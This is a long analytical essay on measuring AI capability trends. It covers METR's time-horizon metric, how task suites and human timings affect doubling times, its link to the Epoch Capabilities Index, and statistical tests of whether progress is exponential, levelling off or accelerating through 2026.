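These percentages are averages over many tasks. On most individual tasks, a model either succeeds every time or fails every time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same pattern across models. If task length alone determined the probability of success and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so other features of a task also strongly affect success.

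### How the tasks affect the doubling time

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. On that suite, the best 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. METR gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where it published them:

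| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its original estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the new suite makes the doubling time a fifth shorter, although most of the models are the same. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. One version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

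ErnestScribbler found that doubling times change by less than 10% when the human times vary but the tasks stay the same. This result may not hold for a different set of tasks.

The human times have errors in both directions. Contractors don't know the project they are working on, which makes their times too long. On tasks from METR's own codebase, they took roughly ten times as long as METR's engineers. But counting only successful attempts makes the times too short. If one person finishes a task in 2 hours and two others give up after 6, the task still counts as 2 hours long. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

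Errors in the human times change the doubling time only if they vary with task length. For example, METR's strongest contractors may have done the hardest tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than a typical contractor would need, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Converting between horizons, raw scores and the ECI

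On METR's suite, a model's raw score nearly determines its time horizon. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a model that improves from 40% to 70% gains about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

The figure of 6 points comes from the spread of task lengths, which run from 1 second to about 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range, each doubling would contain 100/16.7 = 6.0% of them. When a model's horizon doubles, its whole success curve moves one doubling to the right, so the model gains about that share of the tasks.

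The fitting method strengthens the connection between a model's horizon and its weighted score. If every model had the same fixed slope, the best-fitting horizon would be the one at which the expected weighted number of successes equals the actual weighted number. The horizon would then depend only on the weighted score, not on which tasks the model had solved. METR lets the slope vary, so the connection is close but not exact.

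A straight line in raw score and an exponential in minutes are thus much the same result in different units. The conversion depends on how task lengths are distributed in the suite. Suppose the tasks were instead spread evenly by the minute, from zero to 32 hours, and each model solved everything up to its horizon. Models with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would score 3%, 6%, 13%, 25% and 50%, so the raw score would look exponential too.

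The ECI gives similar information. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability estimate *C* to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for checking. The fit had an *R*² of 0.85, which means that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Their formula, in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

They fitted it to METR's earlier estimates, but it also comes fairly close to those from January 2026:

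| Model | *C* | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 214 |

An increase of 0.19 in *C*, or about 4.5 points on the published ECI, doubles the horizon. *C* rises by 0.55 a year at the frontier, so the formula gives a doubling every 4.1 months. The ECI's linear growth and the exponential growth in METR's horizon are therefore largely the same trend measured on different scales.

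The close fit is good evidence that both metrics rank models similarly, but weaker evidence that they measure the same thing, because both rise steadily over time. But the ECI predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median *R*² was 0.62.

### Human time and difficulty

If the ECI and the time horizon carry much the same information, we need another reason to prefer the ECI's straight line or the time horizon's exponential. One argument for the straight line is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so the exponential comes from people rather than AI.

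For example, someone who tries one code per second needs up to 17 minutes to open a three-digit combination lock, 2.8 hours for a four-digit lock and 28 hours for a five-digit lock. If a machine learned to handle one more digit each year, its horizon would grow tenfold a year. We could correctly say either that it improved by one digit a year or that it became ten times better each year.

More generally, suppose that a person of ability *A* needs time *t* for a task of difficulty *D*, where

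ln *t* = *D* − *A*.

If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty *C*, its horizon is *e*<sup>*C*−*A*</sup>. When *C* rises by equal steps, the horizon grows exponentially. The equation also implies that a task's length depends on who does it, since a task that takes one person two hours may take someone else one hour.

Psychologists often model completion times this way, because differences in ability tend to multiply a person's times rather than add a fixed number of minutes. METR's data fit this pattern. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. This shows that people's times differ by multiples, but it doesn't show that difficulty rises in equal steps when time doubles. Checking that would require a separate measure of difficulty, which nobody has.

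Comparing two Claude models gives a more direct reason to doubt that capability is proportional to minutes. After METR's March correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so measured in minutes, one routine update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would describe the update that way.

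These numbers are sensitive to which tasks METR includes. If it leaves out the publicly available ones, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes, and the update no longer exceeds all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair, because any model that more than doubles an earlier horizon produces the same result, as o3 did two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The argument against using minutes as a unit of capability is convincing, but it doesn't establish that each doubling is an equal step. A square-root scale avoids the odd conclusion too, since it puts Opus 4.5 at 17.1 and Opus 4.6 at 26.8. Fithian found a flat stretch of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, which counts against equal doublings.

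Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, while allowing for this flat stretch. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's log horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Fithian's improved fit were. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on software tasks more accurately than it shows task length.

### Paying for work by the hour

The best argument for measuring capability in minutes is that employers buy labour by the hour. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $100 and a two-hour task $200, so a model that can do the longer task replaces twice as much paid work each time it does one. On this view, exponential growth in the time horizon is exponential growth in something people pay for, even if models aren't becoming exponentially more intelligent.

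This is a good reason to care about minutes when pricing a single task. It works less well for a whole job, where savings can level off even as the horizon grows exponentially, because the benefit of a longer horizon depends on how many long tasks the job contains. Suppose that 40% of a company's paid hours go to tasks of up to 1 hour, 25% to tasks of 1–2 hours, 20% to tasks of 2–4 hours, 10% to tasks of 4–8 hours and 5% to longer ones. If a model can do every task up to its horizon, the share of work it can take over rises from 40% to 65%, 85% and 95% as the horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8.

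A longer horizon means that a model can complete longer tasks, not that it produces more output. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people or models could do them in parallel. A long task is one that is hard to split, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. A longer horizon benefits an employer by reducing the need to divide up the work and check it along the way.

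METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of any professional's work. The human completion times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project.

### Success half the time or four times in five

For many jobs, a 50% success rate is too low. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same curve:

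80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

The difference is large for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 12 hours and 70 minutes.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so they form roughly parallel lines on a logarithmic axis. If the 80% horizon stays 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, and both double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does. The choice of threshold matters more when comparing two models. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by 49% and the 80% horizon by only 25%.

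A 99% horizon would be even more useful for unattended work, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

### Modelling choices

METR's March 2026 analysis tested how much the horizons of recent models depend on reasonable choices in the statistics. These were the main effects:

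| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Different success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly somewhat lower |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (range 0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (range 0–50%) |

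The success curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The S-curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there strongly affect the fit and make its slope shallower. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter one. A better model can therefore get a shorter horizon, so the metric doesn't always even rank models in the right order.

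Giving all models one fixed slope would prevent this, because extra successes could then only raise a model's horizon. This method is also simpler and easier to interpret, and it did best when METR tested each method's predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

METR thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. If a task is recorded as taking 20 hours, there is a good chance that someone overestimated it, just as the highest score in a class is often partly luck. METR's expert estimates are especially rough, with 80% of them within a factor of 4 of the true length.

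These corrections can add up. When METR uses only private tasks and allows for errors in their lengths, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from the published 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time changes much less. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, horizons doubled every 138 days if they reached 12 hours in February 2026, and every 163 days if they reached 5 hours 20 minutes. We can be much more confident that horizons have doubled two or three times a year than that any particular model has a 12-hour horizon.

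### Work outside METR's suite

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A figure for "the time horizon of AI" is therefore incomplete without the kind of work it refers to.

The method also works only if the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of AI success. This is true of METR's software tasks, but Fithian notes that METR found only a low correlation for video understanding, and that a later study found the same for a broad range of economic tasks.

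When task length has little effect on whether a model succeeds, the success curve is nearly flat and the horizon becomes unstable. Suppose a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%. With a slope of 1, its horizon grows from 60 minutes to 73. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement raises it to more than 7 hours. We can learn very little about the model from this sevenfold increase, because it results from the flatness of the curve.

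Mathematics gave more consistent results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves produced similar rankings of the AI models and similar horizons. The study still treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on which people and problems it used.

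METR's main suite also favours tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In November 2026 METR added some tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam converts ECI scores to estimate that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work. Part of this gap may come from the method, because an exponential conversion magnifies errors. An error of 10 ECI points would change the horizon by a factor of nearly 5. But explaining a factor of 133 this way would require an error of more than 30 points, so it is much more likely that the tasks models can handle really are shorter in everyday research than on METR's suite.

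### Reaching the top of the suite

Unlike a raw score, a time horizon has no upper limit, because the fitted curve can cross 50% at a length for which the suite has no tasks. Saturation shows up as a widening interval:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
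| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly the suite ran out of hard tasks. On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

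METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May. It published the result as "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Extending the suite is expensive. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that one task costs $16,000, and 50 such tasks cost $800,000. Longer tasks are therefore more likely to have times that are estimated rather than measured, so the top of the scale is the least certain.

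In its November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The reported time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Fithian warns that time and difficulty may not be related in the same way for longer tasks as for shorter ones. If 40-hour and 400-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI models, a small improvement could raise the time horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose more steeply with length than it does among shorter tasks, horizons would grow more slowly even if models improved at the same pace.

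## Testing whether a trend is exponential, levelling off or speeding up

The shape we find for a metric's trend depends on how we fit and compare curves, because several curves can fit the same data closely and then diverge as soon as they extend beyond it. Researchers have claimed that METR's time horizon is already levelling off, that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that it sped up again in 2026.

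### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

METR describes the growth of its time horizon as exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the same data instead. They used the 15 record-setting models on METR's original suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Their curve is

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂),

where *h* is the 50% horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date, σ is the usual S-curve, and γ is the ceiling. The fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, so on this curve the gains had already been shrinking for eight months when the paper came out in February 2026.

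The sigmoid also seemed to fit much better. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons) was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

The result depends on measuring the gaps in minutes. Here are two invented curves for four models:

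| | Measured (minutes) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 125 | 105 | 125 |
| Mean squared error in minutes | | 100 | 19 |
| Mean squared error in log minutes | | 0.008 | 0.93 |

Curve B has a much smaller squared error than curve A in minutes, although it gives model 1 six times its real horizon. In log minutes, curve A has the much smaller error because its only miss is 16%. Squared error in minutes mostly measures how well a curve fits the latest models. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so a curve could be wrong about it by a factor of ten and its squared error would barely change.

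Log minutes suit METR's data better than raw minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 on the January 2026 suite is six hours wide, so it hardly matters whether a curve misses by 5 minutes or 18.

The comparison also favoured the sigmoid in two ways. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes and judged both curves in minutes, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise squared error in log minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters and the exponential two. Because an exponential is a sigmoid with an infinitely high ceiling, the best sigmoid can never fit worse than the best exponential by the same measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves on the data used to fit them.

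A fairer comparison would ask how probable each curve made the horizons that METR measured. If errors are proportional, the probability density of a measured horizon *h*, when the curve predicts *ĥ*, is

*p*(*h*) = exp(−(ln *h* − ln *ĥ*)²/(2*s*²)) / (*hs*√(2π)),

where *s* is the typical error in log minutes. Multiplying the densities for all the models gives each curve a score under the same assumption about noise. The sigmoid should then pay a penalty for its extra parameter.

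### Why growth might level off

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau, which doesn't depend on the contest. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part covers what a model can do without long reasoning, and the reasoning part is zero for models that lack it. Each part follows its own sigmoid. When one flattens, the other can still be rising, so the total may look exponential until the improvements run out. The estimated midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth continues only if developers find another advance as large as reasoning.

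They prove a version of the argument for a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints. The reason is easiest to see from the growth rate. A single sigmoid σ(*x*) grows at the proportional rate 1 − σ(*x*), which falls from 1 to 0 as it passes its midpoint. The product's growth rate is the sum of these rates. With three components, it starts near 3 and falls to about 2, then 1, then 0 as the components flatten in turn.

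Growth slows throughout in this simplified version, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024. The two-part model can reproduce that speed-up because reasoning arrives late and multiplies existing capability.

Ge and colleagues tried different curves for the two parts and got a mean squared error of 204 with sigmoids, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials. This is a better comparison than 27 against 340 because all three versions used the same fitting method. But it still measures error in minutes on the original data, whereas the method fitted passes and failures on individual tasks.

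### How the sigmoid did on later models

The preprint is dated 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Results from that model and its successors can be used to test both curves, because neither curve could have been fitted to them.

The single sigmoid's ceiling must be below 317 minutes. Its mean squared error is 27.37 over 15 models, so the squared errors sum to 411 and the curve can't miss any one model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the original suite, so the curve was at about 158 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out. The curve had reached its midpoint, which is half its ceiling, two months earlier, when it was lower still.

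METR's later estimates use the January 2026 suite, on which GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes. Scaling the ceiling by the same factor gives 8.2 hours. For the exponential, we can start from GPT-5's 214 minutes and use the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January:

| Model | Release | Highest possible sigmoid ceiling | Exponential | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8.2 hours | 9 hours | About 12 hours |
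| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 8.2 hours | 13 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8.2 hours | 30 hours | About a working week |

Opus 4.6 alone isn't conclusive, because METR's stricter estimate for it was only 5 hours 20 minutes. The lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is barely above the ceiling. But a working week is about 40 hours, nearly five times the ceiling. The conversion between suites is rough and METR has since added new tasks, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap. The exponential forecast was also too low, though by much less.

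The two-part model allowed more growth. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential, which doubles every 196 days, until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from GPT-5, that exponential gives only about 8 hours for April 2026, so the two-part forecast was probably too low even before its plateau began.

These results count against two particular curves, but they don't rule out a sigmoid with a higher ceiling. When an exponential is at *E*, a sigmoid that began on the same path and has a ceiling of γ is at *E*/(1 + *E*/γ). With a ceiling of 100 hours, the sigmoid would be at 40 hours when the exponential was at 67. METR's estimates for recent models are too uncertain to distinguish the two reliably. Ge and colleagues were right that the data could not exclude a plateau, even though the plateau they fitted came too soon.

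### The 2024 acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress on their capability scale had sped up by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the factor of two that they required to call a change an acceleration.

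Epoch AI later extended the data back to 2021 and found a similar speed-up, of 90%, starting in the same month. The estimate of the earlier pace depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns against relying on.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated models that suddenly began improving faster. They gave the models benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then tried to detect the change from the scores alone. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

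The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of histories with no acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that progress has sped up, and the method always detects a real speed-up. In 100 cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 40% of the time.

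The method produces false alarms partly because it searches for the date that best divides the data, and random noise will usually make some date look like a turning point. If we could test ten dates independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

The false-alarm rate weakens the evidence for an acceleration in April 2024. If 38% of the simulated histories with a steady trend produce a ratio above 2, at least 38% produce one above 1.95. The simulations may be noisier than the real data, but a breakpoint fit alone is still weak evidence of acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study.

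### Predicting data the curve has not seen

In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stronger test to compare eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve with many parameters gains little from following random bumps in the early data, because those bumps don't help predict later results.

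Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months, a period it had chosen beforehand. It also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version used only models that set a record on release. Another filled in daily values between records so that a busy release schedule would not look like rapid progress.

Three of the four metrics showed evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. For the other three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

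This is much better evidence of a speed-up than a single breakpoint, but it doesn't establish the form of the speed-up, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The test also wasn't entirely blind, since researchers already knew about reasoning models when they decided to divide the data that way. Epoch AI adds that the three metrics concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily check answers and use them in training.

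Reasoning may not explain the whole change either. Epoch AI now puts the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but its scores for non-reasoning models don't lie on a steady line:

| Period | Start and end | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 11.1 |

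Non-reasoning models thus gained about 11 points in the second year, close to the pace of reasoning models. The contrast with the first year is partly due to starting from GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models at the time and whose score is uncertain (90% interval 121 to 130). Still, progress seems to have sped up several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

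METR's data suggest a similar date. When the horizons are refitted many times, each time with a random fifth of the models removed, half of the breakpoints fall between late February and early May 2024. This timing could mean that training methods improved before models began reasoning at length, or that the tests changed.

### Sharper tests as an alternative explanation

Benchmarks released since 2024 have steeper slopes than older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. If the scale doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to speed up.

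For example, suppose capability rises by one unit a year and is measured first with tests that have a slope of 0.5, then with tests that have a slope of 1. Someone who assumes every test has a slope of 1 will measure progress of 0.5 units a year at first and 1 unit a year later, so the pace appears to double even though the models improve steadily.

METR's suite may have a similar break between short and long tasks. Its shortest tasks come mostly from SWAA and take a single step, while most of the others come from HCAST and take many. Long tasks can separate models more sharply because small differences in accuracy per step compound, but METR's curve for each model has one slope for both kinds of task. The best raw scores start to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where models have run out of short tasks to solve and begun to make progress on the long ones.

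The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should remove most of the problem. But the fitting method in Ho and colleagues' paper includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero. With the penalty, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Without it, the ratio is about 2. If 2 is correct, the published scale exaggerates gains on the newer benchmarks by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. Dividing the measured speed-up of 1.95 by 1.33 leaves 1.46. This calculation is rough, because changing the penalty also changes the estimated capabilities, but it suggests that the slopes could explain a substantial part of the acceleration, though not all of it.

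The newer benchmarks are also weighted towards subjects that suit reasoning models, and correcting the slopes can't fix that. This makes the agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon weaker evidence than it seems. Both measures move from older, simpler tasks to longer ones that need more reasoning, so both trends could steepen for the same reason.

The WeirdML result fits this explanation, since that index uses one benchmark with a shallow slope and shows no acceleration. The mathematics index is harder to interpret. It accelerates even though it covers only mathematics, which is evidence against a change of subject as the cause. But its only benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30–40% lower than the others.

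Part of the change must come from the models themselves. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, reasoning models began 4.7 points above non-reasoning models in September 2024. Sharper tests might exaggerate a gap between models released at the same time, but they can't produce a gap between models of equal ability. The gap might still be mostly in mathematics and coding.

Results from a single collection of tasks would help to separate the two explanations. If progress on HCAST alone sped up in 2024, the seam between collections can't be the cause, but if it didn't, the seam is the likely cause. Models from before 2024 fail nearly all the longer tasks, so the pace of earlier progress is hard to measure. New tasks would have to cover the easier end of the range with slopes as steep as those at the harder end.

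Another way to test whether the bend comes from the tasks or from reasoning is to compare the leaders with slower developers, whose models cross the 25% mark on METR's suite later. If the tasks cause the bend, each developer's trend should bend at about the same score, even if they reach it in different years. If reasoning causes it, each trend should bend when that developer adopts reasoning, whatever the score. This test would require results for many models that never set a record, which frontier charts leave out.

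### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

A new claim of acceleration followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with an internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic fitted two lines to its frontier and reported the ratio of their slopes for different breakpoints:

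| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The scores are the same in both rows. Moving the breakpoint by less than three months changes the result from just under a doubling to more than a quadrupling.

Mythos Preview accounts for nearly all of the change. Anthropic later put its score 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If the faster trend started *T* years before Mythos Preview, its slope has to be about 13.6 + 5.8/*T* points a year to reach that score. A break 12 months earlier gives a speed-up of 1.4 times, a break 6 months earlier gives 1.9, and a break 2 months earlier gives 3.6. One unusually good model can therefore produce almost any speed-up, depending on when we assume the new trend began.

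Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, but it looks less exceptional when compared with models from every company. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale. The public trend for that week was 159.5, with a 90% range from about 157 to 164.

The estimate of 161 comes from converting Anthropic's scores, so it isn't independent evidence. The difference comes largely from the comparison group. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the public trend when it came out, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's index also probably gives more weight to coding and long computer-based tasks, which Todd considers more relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research.

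Todd considers three explanations besides a fluke or catching up. Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, as the price of Mythos Preview suggests, in which case it can't repeat the jump every few months. AI may be learning general skills for carrying out long tasks, in which case the acceleration should continue. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd doubts this effect was large enough, because making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

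Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only 1 point above Anthropic's earlier trend. It did not affect the estimated speed-up because it scored below Mythos Preview and so was not part of the frontier. A single outlier can therefore keep a frontier trend high for months.

### The frontier in late 2026

Todd named in advance some results that would support an acceleration, including whether the next one or two major models were also above trend on the ECI. Epoch AI has published a trend line that makes this easy to check. The line uses record-setting models up to 9 June 2026, so the later rows below are predictions:

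| Model | Release | ECI | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | About 166 | About +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | +6 |

Until the end of the summer, the public index gave no evidence of acceleration. Two new models stayed close to the trend line, and no model broke the record between 9 June and 1 September. But in autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 scored right at the upper limit of the 90% prediction range for 9 November (173.9), about five months ahead of the trend. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

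This is the strongest evidence of a recent speed-up on the public index, particularly because two companies reached the same level. But the measured pace again depends on which model we start from. The frontier rose 28 points a year from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, twice the earlier trend, and 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Its published figures for GPT-6 Astra have ranged from 166 to 169, a difference equal to half of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

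Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI has automated some parts of the research while people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

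A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite. He told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

Both statements can be true. Four releases in five weeks show a faster schedule, but not how much better each model was. AI could also be doing a large share of the research without changing the slope of the index, if further improvements are becoming harder to find. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that AI contributes little to research. If the trend bent upward, that would also be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

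### Checks before reporting a shape

The safest breakpoint is one chosen before anyone has seen the scores, such as the date of an outside event like the release of the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. If the date has to be estimated from the data, the analyst can run the same search on simulated histories with steady progress and report how often it finds a bend at least as large as the one in the real data. Epoch AI points out that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case a single breakpoint is the wrong model.

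A new slope can be estimated reliably only when enough time has passed since its starting date. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2. If two models have independent errors of that size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The slope between them is then uncertain by 2.8 points a year if they are a year apart, but by 17 points a year if they are two months apart, which is more than the trend of 14 points a year.

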